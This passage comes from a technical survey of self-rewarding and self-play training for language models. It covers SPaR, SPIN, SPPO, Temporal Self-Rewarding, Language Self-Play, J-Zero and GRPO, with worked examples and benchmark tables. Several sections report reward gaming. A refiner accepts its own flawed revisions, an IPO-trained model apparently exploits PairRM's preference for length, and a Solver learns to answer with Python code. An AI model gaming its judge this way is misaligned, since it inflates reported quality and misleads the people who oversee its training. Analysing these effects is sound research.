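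3. A failed response becomes the root of a search tree. The refiner reads the response and the list of unmet constraints, writes several revisions, and judges each in the same way. It revises the failures again until one passes or the search reaches its limit.
4. The root becomes the rejected response in a DPO pair and the successful revision becomes the chosen one. The failed attempts in between are left out.
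5. The refiner learns by imitation from the last step of each successful search and from judgements that matched the majority.

The pairs therefore come only from instructions where the refiner classified the policy's response as wrong. Each round used 10,000 prompts and about 5,000 pairs.

Voting did little to improve the initial refiner's judgments. Cheng and colleagues tested the refiner on LLMBar, a set of instructions each paired with one response that follows it and one that does not. Using five votes instead of one raised accuracy from 68.0% to 68.5% on the ordinary examples and from 63.9% to 64.7% on deliberately misleading ones. The refiner must have repeated most of its errors across votes.

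### A small search tree

The invented tree below shows two revisions per failed response to the instruction "Write a story about a baker in under 100 words, ending with 'The devil is in the details.'"

| Response | Revised from | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | – | 90 words; ends with the baker going home | Fail, required ending missing |
| A | Root | Adds the required sentence, then one more about the baker | Fail, sentence not at the end |
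| B | Root | Adds a paragraph with the right ending; 112 words | Fail, too long |
| A1 | A | Drops the extra sentence but changes "is" to "was" | Fail, wrong wording |
| A2 | A | Shortens the extra sentence but keeps it | Fail, sentence not at the end |
| B1 | B | Cuts a description of the shop; 97 words | Pass |
| B2 | B | Cuts a description of the oven; 104 words | Fail, too long |

Breadth-first search works level by level. The refiner writes and judges A and B, then all four of their revisions, and finds B1 after six revisions. DPO trains the policy to prefer B1 to the root. Both are about the same baker on the same day, but B1 has lost the description of the shop, which is still an irrelevant difference. The same tree is also used to train the refiner to turn B, with its judgement, into B1.

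Depth-first search follows one line of revision to the depth limit before trying another. With a limit of three levels, if B1 were the first revision to pass, the search would write A, A1, two revisions of A1, A2, two revisions of A2, B and B1, for a total of nine. If A1 had passed, it would have stopped after two. Breadth-first search also has the advantage of finding a success with as few successive rewrites as possible, which should keep that success closer to the root.

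The two tree searches did equally well in practice. The team tested the final refiner on 200 held-out failures, and GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of the revisions from each search, compared with 69.5% when the refiner made a single attempt. With the same amount of compute as the tree searches, repeatedly revising one response reached 71.0%, and picking the best of several separate revisions reached 74.0%. The training runs allowed a search budget of 15 but expanded only 3.7 nodes on average.

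### Does the closer match help?

Cheng and colleagues used two artificial tasks to isolate the effect of irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected responses. In one, the model had to write a given letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected response was always in lowercase with the wrong count. The chosen response had the right count, in lowercase for the "refined" pairs and in capitals for the "interfering" ones. When trained on interfering pairs, the model quickly learned to write capitals but didn't learn to count as well as it did with refined pairs.

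In the other task, a story had to begin and end with two given sentences, and the rejected story lacked one of them. The chosen response either kept the same story or placed the sentences around a different one. Training on pairs with the same story improved the model, but training on pairs with different stories left it worse at the task than before.

The letter task exaggerates the problem because every chosen response differs from its partner in the same irrelevant way. The story task is closer to ordinary sampling. In SPaR's real data the gap was smaller, with an average string similarity of 0.90 for revised pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled ones.

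The team also removed parts of the method to measure each one's contribution. The IFEval results below use strict grading and are reported both per prompt and per instruction. FollowBench has 820 prompts with more subjective constraints, such as style, and is graded partly by a model. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

| | IFEval, prompts | IFEval, instructions | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
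| Full method, three rounds | 78.0 | 83.7 | 68.8 |
| Without tree search | 76.0 | 82.9 | 67.1 |
| Without iterative training | 77.1 | 83.5 | 66.8 |
| Without revised pairs | 75.4 | 82.1 | 65.7 |

Removing the revised pairs hurt performance the most on all three measures. The loss on IFEval is 14 of 541 prompts, which supports the argument but is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Removing tree search also leaves fewer and easier pairs, because fewer failures get repaired and the hardest ones drop out, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search itself.

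### Three rounds of training and where the help came from

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct over the course of training. The IFEval figure is the average of four scoring methods. In the last column, the refiner also searches for better answers at inference time.

| | Original | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (%) | 77.9 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
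| FollowBench (%) | 63.5 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.4 |

In 2024, SPaR's third-round model narrowly beat GPT-4 Turbo's 81.3% on IFEval, though that comparison is now only of historical interest. The gain is still good evidence of improvement, because a model cannot raise its IFEval score by matching a judge's preferences. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming held steady or rose slightly. In the team's own comparison, SPaR also scored higher than the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding loops.

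For the smaller models, GPT-4o-mini supplied the starting data: answers to 8,000 prompts for the policy, and about 9,000 judgements and 3,000 revisions for the refiner. Training on this data added almost nothing to the 8B model's IFEval score, but it accounted for 3.3 of the 5.3 points the model gained on FollowBench. It raised Mistral-7B's IFEval average from 57.5% to 65.8%, and the three rounds that followed raised it to 75.5%.

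Llama-3-70B-Instruct was trained without this stage and still went from 83.4% to 86.1%, so the rounds can work without answers and judgements from another model. Its prompts still depended on a strong model, which had added constraints to all 43,000 instructions, following a list of constraint types, and checked that the constraints did not conflict.

The 8B refiner's improvement as a judge came more from seed training with GPT-4o-mini's data than from self-training. Seed training raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 53.8% to 65.5%, and three rounds of self-training added 2.8 points. The final 68.3% is just above GPT-4o-mini's 67.4%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the seed data does not limit the method, but a lead of 0.9 points on a test of 419 pairs is too small to establish that.

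### When the refiner passes its own revisions

In the test on 200 held-out failures, the final refiner also graded its own revisions and accepted far more of them than GPT-4o did. The table shows the percentage each grader accepted.

| Source of the revision | GPT-4o | Final refiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Final refiner, single attempt | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Final refiner, best of several | 74.0 | 80.0 |
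| Final refiner, repeated revision | 71.0 | 82.0 |
| Final refiner, breadth-first search | 79.0 | 90.5 |

With breadth-first search, the refiner accepted 181 revisions and GPT-4o accepted 158. GPT-4o therefore rejected at least 23 of the revisions the refiner accepted, about one in eight. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but the refiner's acceptance of a revision is clearly less reliable than it appears.

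The paper describes the gap as a possible self-evaluation bias, a tendency of judges to favour their own output. The single attempts suggest another cause, because the refiner generated those too but passed slightly fewer of them than GPT-4o did. The gap appears only when revisions are selected using the refiner's own judgements. A search that continues until the refiner accepts a revision will find good revisions, but also bad ones that the refiner wrongly accepts. Going from a single attempt to breadth-first search raised the pass rate by 25.5 points when the refiner was the judge and by 9.5 points when GPT-4o was.

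The final refiner had not produced any training pairs, so its errors would have entered the training data only in a fourth round. The paper does not report how earlier refiners graded their own revisions, which also makes the drop in search length ambiguous. On Llama-3-8B, the average number of expanded nodes fell from 4.3 to 3.4 over the three rounds. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a stronger model, but a refiner that accepted revisions more readily would also stop sooner. Still, searching with the refiner when answering raised the IFEval score by 1.9 points, so its judgments contained useful information.

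### Pairs that are too similar

Making the two responses in a pair more alike risks making both less likely during training, even as the DPO margin widens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses. But when they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals over other responses to unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

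Their analysis traces the effect to pairs with similar internal representations. A score based on those representations identified the harmful pairs, while measures based on shared words did not. SPaR's string similarity of 0.90 therefore does not show how prone its pairs are to displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists similar pairs among the suspected causes. It also cites earlier findings that DPO tends to weaken performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and displacement can do harm.

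Training on minimal revisions may need a loss that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that plain DPO on revised pairs improved the best MixEval-Hard score by only 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for DPO on independent samples ranked by GPT-4 Turbo, though the two were about equal on a second version of the test. With a loss that explicitly raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, revised pairs gained 7.65 points and ranked samples 4.65. SPaR uses a weaker safeguard, adding an imitation loss on the chosen response with a weight of 0.1. Razin and colleagues found that such a term helps, but less than removing the most similar pairs.

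Other remedies keep the same pairs but penalise the rejected response less. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor between 0 and 1. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token in the rejected response a separate weight, so that training barely penalises tokens estimated to be needed for the preferred behaviour too. In the story example, that might protect the parts of *Hansel and Gretel* that have nothing wrong with them.

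*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) pairs two runs of an agent at the step where they diverge and filters the pairs with the benchmark's own correctness labels. During training, one can check whether the chosen response has become more likely than it was under the reference model. Across 16 DPO configurations, this simple check was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than the size of the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

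Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, put the two requirements for a good pair into one ratio:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the gap between the scores an external reward model gives the two responses, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two independent samples have a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 430 and a log-probability difference of 120. A pair made by revision with the same reward gap, an edit distance of 40 and a log-probability difference of 10 has a ratio about eleven times as high.

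Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal tried, the average ratio correlated moderately with improvement on AlpacaEval (0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone), though the relationship flattened out at high values. SPaR raises the ratio by shrinking the denominator, while another method enlarges the gap in the numerator.

### Shrinking contrast

In an ordinary self-rewarding loop, both responses in each pair come from the current policy, so as the policy improves, its worst responses improve along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tracked this over four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as an outside scorer. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the internal representations of the two became more similar.

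Their explanation starts from the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards. The factor $1 - \sigma(\hat r)$ lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot compensate for a vanishing bracket. The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two responses, Wang and colleagues show that, under smoothness assumptions,

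$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

As the representations converge, the two directions cancel and the pair has almost nothing to teach.

The argument explains a slowdown better than it explains the collapse the paper predicts. The constant $C$ depends on the pair, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients anyway. The ordinary loop also did not collapse in these experiments, as its length-controlled win rate was still rising in the fourth round. A simpler problem is that the judge's labels become less reliable as the quality gap shrinks.

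### Rejected responses from the past, chosen ones from the future

Temporal Self-Rewarding maintains the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses by using three versions of the model. In an invented example, the current model's seven responses to a prompt score between 3.6 and 4.7. An ordinary loop would pair the response that scored 4.7 with the one that scored 3.6.

In the first phase, the initial fine-tuned model also writes seven responses, and the current model scores them. If the worst of these scores 2.1, it replaces the response that scored 3.6 as the rejected one. This is called anchored rejection. Training the current model on these pairs with DPO produces a temporary "future" model.

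In the second phase, the future model writes seven responses to the same prompt, and the current model scores those too. If the best one scores 4.9, it replaces the response that scored 4.7 as the chosen response, and the gap between the chosen and rejected scores has now grown from 1.1 to 2.8. The team then discards the future model and trains the current one afresh on the new pairs.

The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 8.73%. GPT-4o did the grading.

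| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Past model only | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |
| Past and future models | 20.48 | 27.94 | – | – |

(Another table in the paper gives 24.08 instead of 20.48.) The full method stops after two rounds because each round requires two DPO runs, for a total of four, the same as the ordinary loop. Wang and colleagues describe the compute as equal on this basis, but the full method requires more sampling. It generates and scores 21 responses per prompt in each round, or 42 over two rounds, compared with 28 over four rounds if the ordinary loop samples seven each time.

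Whether the past or the future model matters more depends on whether methods are compared after the same number of DPO runs or the same number of rounds. The paper mainly credits the past model. With four DPO runs each, the past model adds 5.8 points to the ordinary loop and the future model adds another 2.2. After two rounds each, the past model adds 4.0 points and the future model 7.0. In round 1 the past and current models are identical, so anchored rejection only provides seven more samples from which to pick the worst, and it adds only about one point.

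The emphasis on rejected responses seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and that changing the rejected ones makes little difference. But they allow for an exception when the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly the same, because the ratio in their formula is then close to 1 everywhere. A late round of self-rewarding is close to that case. Their result is also a reason to expect the future model to help, since it supplies better chosen responses.

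The benefit varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-7B the method reached 34.01%, compared with 21.53% for the ordinary loop, and on Mistral-7B it reached 30.58%, compared with 25.48%. On Llama 3.1 70B the lead was only 3 points, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama there was none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only amplify improvements that self-judging already produces. It also needs the usual outside data to start, in this case 5,000 answers from public datasets and 1,871 GPT-4o evaluations that agreed with existing rankings.

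Anchoring can also create a systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses where there was only an accidental one, for example in length. If the policy's answers have grown longer during training, a response from the initial model will usually be shorter than the chosen one, and training on such pairs favours longer answers. The second-round results are consistent with this. On Mistral-7B, the raw win rate rose from 32.05% to 35.16%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 32.11% to 30.58%. The smallest Llama showed the same pattern. So did the 8B model when Auto-J, an external 13-billion-parameter judge, scored the responses; the raw rate rose by 4 points and the length-controlled rate fell by almost 7. When the 8B model judged its own responses, both rates rose.

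## Self-play as a game between copies of a model

Anchored rejection sets the current model against an earlier version of itself, which many papers would call self-play. The term covers three different arrangements, not all of which involve a model judging its own outputs.

- An earlier version of the model is the opponent. Training teaches the current version to prefer responses from a fixed dataset to those its predecessor wrote. No judge is necessary, because the source of a response determines its label.
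- Two policies compete to write the response that a preference model favours. Both policies can be copies of one model, but the preference model decides who wins, and in the methods below it comes from outside.
- One model fills several roles, such as setting tasks and solving them. The scores may come from an outside reward model, from the model itself, or from both. SPaR's policy and refiner are a case of this, and there the refiner does judge the policy's responses.

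### Playing against last round's model

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which needs only prompts with good responses, the same data as supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the previous round's model writes its own response to every prompt. Training always treats the dataset's response as chosen and the model's as rejected.

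One prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The starting model's answer gave exact but probably made-up percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about current data and then named buses. After one round of training, the model's answer had no percentages.

The loss has the same form as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

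Here $y$ is the dataset's response and $y'$ is the response of $\pi_t$, the previous round's model, which is also the reference model. The constant $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$ in DPO. The new model learns to distinguish the dataset's responses from the previous model's, and then becomes the opponent in the next round.

Training stops when the model matches the data. If $\pi_t$ already generates every response with the same probability as the dataset, then $y$ and $y'$ are draws from the same distribution, so the margin inside $\sigma$ averages zero whatever the new model does. Because $-\log \sigma$ is convex, the average loss cannot fall below its value at a margin of zero, 0.693, which the unchanged model already achieves. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that while the distributions differ, some value of $\lambda$ allows another round to reduce the loss.

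If each round reached the minimum of its loss, the next model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose 60% of the dataset's answers to questions like the Southampton one contain a disclaimer, but only 20% of the model's do. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's share would rise to 38%, 49% and 55% over three rounds. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in all but the last round of the experiments, it would overshoot to almost 100% and then swing back. The proof therefore shows at what point training can stop changing the model, but not that training with these settings reaches that point. The settings presumably worked because each round ended with the loss still far above its minimum.

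SPIN used 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat200k dataset. Its starting model was a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on the same dataset.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks (%) | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA, common falsehoods (%) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
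| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |

Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the average to 57.23%, so the model learned something from the contrast with its own responses that it had not learned from imitation. Starting from the same model, DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached 61.31%, and SPIN passed that score in its second round.

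Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was nearing its limit. But some of the slowdown was deliberate, because they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 in the last one, and both changes make the steps smaller.

The limit follows from the labels, because SPIN treats the model's answer as the rejected one even when it is better than the dataset's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and suggest replacing the fixed target with one that changes. When they continued training from the last round with DPO on the GPT-4 pairs, the average rose to 64.05%, so the model could still improve with information from another source.

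"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" describes the target as human data, but the UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models. The trained model in this experiment could therefore at best match the quality of those models, and some of the gain is probably knowledge transferred from them.

### Preferences that go in circles

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can only represent preferences that fit all responses into one order. Suppose three readers rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that matched these majorities would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so they give a probability of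 one half for every pair, although two in three readers prefer the same response in each pair.

Each reader in this example is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that such cycles can occur as an argument against reward models, and notes that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls the assumption of a single order a decisive disadvantage of much of the theory.

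The alternative is a preference model, which reads both responses and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a person would prefer $y$ to $y'$. This defines a game in which two policies each write a response and a policy's payoff is the probability that its response wins. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because this game treats both players alike, one policy can serve for both:

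$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

No other policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In the three-reader case, $\pi^*$ writes each answer a third of the time, because a policy that favoured A would lose to one that always wrote C.

Munos and colleagues compare the two approaches on a population of three groups whose combined preferences again form a cycle. If one group makes up 27% of people and the others 36% each, a policy that maximises reward always gives the same answer. The equilibrium policy gives the three answers 36%, 36% and 27% of the time. If the smallest group grew to just over a third, the reward-maximising policy would switch completely to a different answer, while the equilibrium policy would change only slightly.

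The preference model still limits how good the equilibrium policy can be. If the model favours padded answers, the equilibrium policy, which no other policy can beat, will pad its answers.

### One step of SPPO

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approaches the equilibrium by having the policy play against itself. In each round, it raises the probability of responses that beat the policy's own typical output:

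$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and the policy currently writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If a match between identical responses counts as half a win, A's win rate is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.53$. The table shows one step with $\eta = 5$. Subtracting 0.5 from the win rates makes the multipliers easier to read and does not affect the result, because the new shares are rescaled to add up to 100%.

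| Response | Current share | Win rate | Multiplier, $\exp(5 \times (\text{win rate} - 0.5))$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.53 | 1.16 | 55.7% |
| B | 30% | 0.41 | 0.64 | 18.4% |
| C | 20% | 0.56 | 1.35 | 25.9% |

A gains probability even though it usually loses to C, because the policy writes B often enough for A to win most of its matches. After the step, A's win rate is 0.48 and C's is 0.61, so the next round shifts probability from A to C. B's probability rises again once C is common enough.

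The policy therefore circles the equal mix, and this step has taken it further away. This is why the paper's convergence proof is about the average of all the policies so far. With suitably small steps, the gap between that average and the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with $\eta = 1{,}000$ and used the last policy instead of the average, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for the models they tested.

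A language model has far too many possible responses to update each one directly, so SPPO trains on a sample with a squared-error loss:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

In the example, the target for B is a fall of $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$ nats. The ½ stands in for the normalising sum that cancels in DPO. It is nearly exact in the example, but Wu and colleagues calculate that the constant should be close to 1 when $\eta$ is 1,000 and the responses have a clear order. They treat ½ as a baseline that need not be exact. Using a constant gives each response its own target, so a winning response should become more likely and a losing one less likely, which guards against the likelihood displacement that DPO allows.

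All the preference judgments in SPPO come from PairRM, an external model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preference data. In each round, the policy writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, PairRM compares them, and the policy trains on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. SPPO is therefore a self-play method in which the policy doesn't judge its own responses. It would become self-rewarding if the policy made the pairwise comparisons instead of PairRM.

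With PairRM as the judge for both methods, SPPO improved more steadily than iterative DPO. On Mistral-7B, SPPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.79% to 28.53% between the first and third rounds, while DPO's fell from 23.81% to 22.30%. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the game itself. Estimating win rates from two responses instead of five gave almost the same final figure, 28.26%. This suggests that the form of the loss matters more than an accurate estimate of the win rate against the whole policy.

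A model could win the game without writing better answers. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with IPO, a related loss, and PairRM preferred its third-round version to SPPO's. But the IPO model won only 20.06% on AlpacaEval, and its answers were about 600 characters longer than SPPO's. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had exploited PairRM's preference for length. *S-SPPO* (2026) objects instead that the gap between a win rate and one half is uncalibrated, and adjusts the gap for how similar the two responses are in meaning.

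Munos and colleagues avoid the circling by changing the opponent. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the initial model, with a penalty for moving away from the initial model. In an idealised setting where each response's probability can vary separately, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so the algorithm doesn't need to store or average earlier policies. They tested practical versions on summarising text, again with a separate preference model.

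### When the model also sets the tasks

SPIN and SPPO still need a supply of prompts. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, has a model write its own. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct alternates between two roles according to its prompt, writing a task as the Challenger and answering it as the Solver.

A separate reward model scores several answers to each task. Training on the answers follows GRPO. Training also reinforces the Challenger for writing tasks whose average score is below the batch average. If a batch has two tasks that average 0.8 and 0.4, the Challenger becomes more likely to write tasks like the second.

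But a task can also get low scores because it is nonsense. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model discourages meaningless text. A frozen copy of that model also gives each exchange a quality score out of seven, with points for a clear request as well as a useful answer. Both roles receive this score as reward, so the Challenger also gains when the exchange is good. The quality score is the method's only form of self-judging. The team added it after some games had degenerated. With an older reward model, for example, the Solver had learned to answer most requests with Python code.

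Neither safeguard checks whether a task is possible. After 500 training steps, one printed task calls for an explanation of how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, another calls for a working submarine that reaches a depth of 100 metres with a single 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver's answer includes a warning that this may be impossible, followed by a design that assumes the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

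On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o compared the trained models with the original. Ties count separately, so the original would win about a third of the time against itself. Language Self-Play won 40.6% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning with the same reward model on an existing set of prompts, which won 40.9%. Without the quality score, Language Self-Play won 40.1%.

When self-play followed that reinforcement learning, the win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the quality score but fell to 40.0% without it. About 14 of the roughly 18 additional wins came from the Vicuna set, 80 conversational questions that resemble what the Challenger writes. Performance fell on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests.

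### Training the judge alongside the players

*J-Zero*, which appeared in August 2026, adds a judge that keeps learning. The Challenger and Solver start from the same Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and then train separately. The Judge is a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Role | Language Self-Play | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Reward model's score plus quality score | Judge's score, from 0 to 1 |
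| Challenger | Average quality score minus the Solver's average reward | 1 minus the Solver's average score, minus a repetition penalty, with a minimum of 0 |
| Judge | Does not train | Learns from pairs whose order follows from how the responses arose |

The repetition penalty for a task grows with the share of the batch that has similar wording. Suppose the Solver averages 0.4 on a task, a tenth of the batch has similar wording, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The Challenger's reward is then $1 - 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.5$. For a task in the wrong format, the reward is −1 minus the same penalty.

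Before the Solver trains, J-Zero selects the tasks on which the Solver's answers vary most in score. This tends to remove tasks that are far too hard or too easy, since all the answers to them score about the same. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes another method, SPICE, that builds a similar test into the Challenger's reward, which favours questions whose answers vary by a particular amount.

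The Judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver is trained to answer tasks. In the other, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results into an answer that counts as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

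Claude Opus 4.8 served as an outside judge of these labels for the 4-billion-parameter model. The Solver's answer beat the Challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. The combined answer won only 21.1% in the first round, first passed half in the fourth, and later reached 70 to 80%. Most labels of the second kind were therefore wrong for the first three rounds. Using them throughout still gave a better final result than leaving them out, but introducing them later might have worked even better.

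The table gives average scores for the same model, in per cent. R-Zero is an earlier self-play method that rewards answers by majority vote.

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

R-Zero peaked in its second round, while J-Zero was still improving in its tenth. *J-Zero* attributes the longer improvement to its trained judge, and the version with a frozen judge did level off after about three rounds. But that version still achieved more than four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths of the gain on open-ended ones. About two-thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.22% to 28.56%.

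### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that no prompts or answers from an existing dataset enter the loop, but human preferences still enter through the reward model. Language Self-Play and J-Zero both use reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which was trained on preferences that people and AI systems curated together. R-Zero has no such model, so J-Zero's lead over it partly reflects the value of a good reward model. Even the frozen-judge version of J-Zero beat R-Zero on both kinds of task.

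The choice of reward model can decide whether self-play works. When Kuba and colleagues used the older reward model that had rewarded Python answers, higher rewards did not lead to higher AlpacaEval scores for any method they tried. Higher rewards did lead to higher scores when they used Skywork's model. They accept that, without checkable answers, the quality of the reward model's scores limits how good the policy can become.

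People also wrote the prompts that define the roles, and Language Self-Play started from a model that Meta had already trained as an assistant. For J-Zero and its competitors, the researchers stopped training when the average benchmark score began to fall and kept the last checkpoint before the decline. They therefore used the same benchmarks to help choose the models and to evaluate them.

J-Zero's judge comes from a different model family than its policy, so the method is not self-rewarding in the strict sense. The paper leaves for future work a version in which one base model fills all three roles and the judge writes critiques instead of only giving scores.

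## Self-judging during reinforcement learning

J-Zero trains its policy by reinforcement learning, but the rewards come from a model of a different family. Several other methods take the rewards from the policy itself or from a copy of it.

Reinforcement learning differs from the DPO loops mainly in how often the model is updated. The DPO loops label responses to thousands of prompts before each round of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a few responses to each prompt in a small batch, the judge scores them, the weights change, and the updated model responds to the next batch. This keeps the training data current, but it also gives the model more chances to learn responses that the judge scores too highly. If a response gets an undeserved high score, similar responses become more likely at the next step, and the judge scores those too. Yuan and colleagues' main results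 came from two rounds of DPO, while a reinforcement-learning run can have hundreds of steps.

### How GRPO uses a group of scores

Most of these methods use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

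$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Here are the four invented answers about the Moon from earlier, with a mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 0.64.

| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, full and correct | 4.33 | +1.17 |
| B, correct without an explanation | 4.00 | +0.65 |
| C, one correct sentence | 2.67 | −1.43 |
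| D, fluent and false | 3.33 | −0.39 |

Every token in a response normally shares that response's advantage. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over tokens and responses:

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a token in A is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the generating policy, or a token in C is less than 0.8 times as likely. This limits how far one batch can move the policy.

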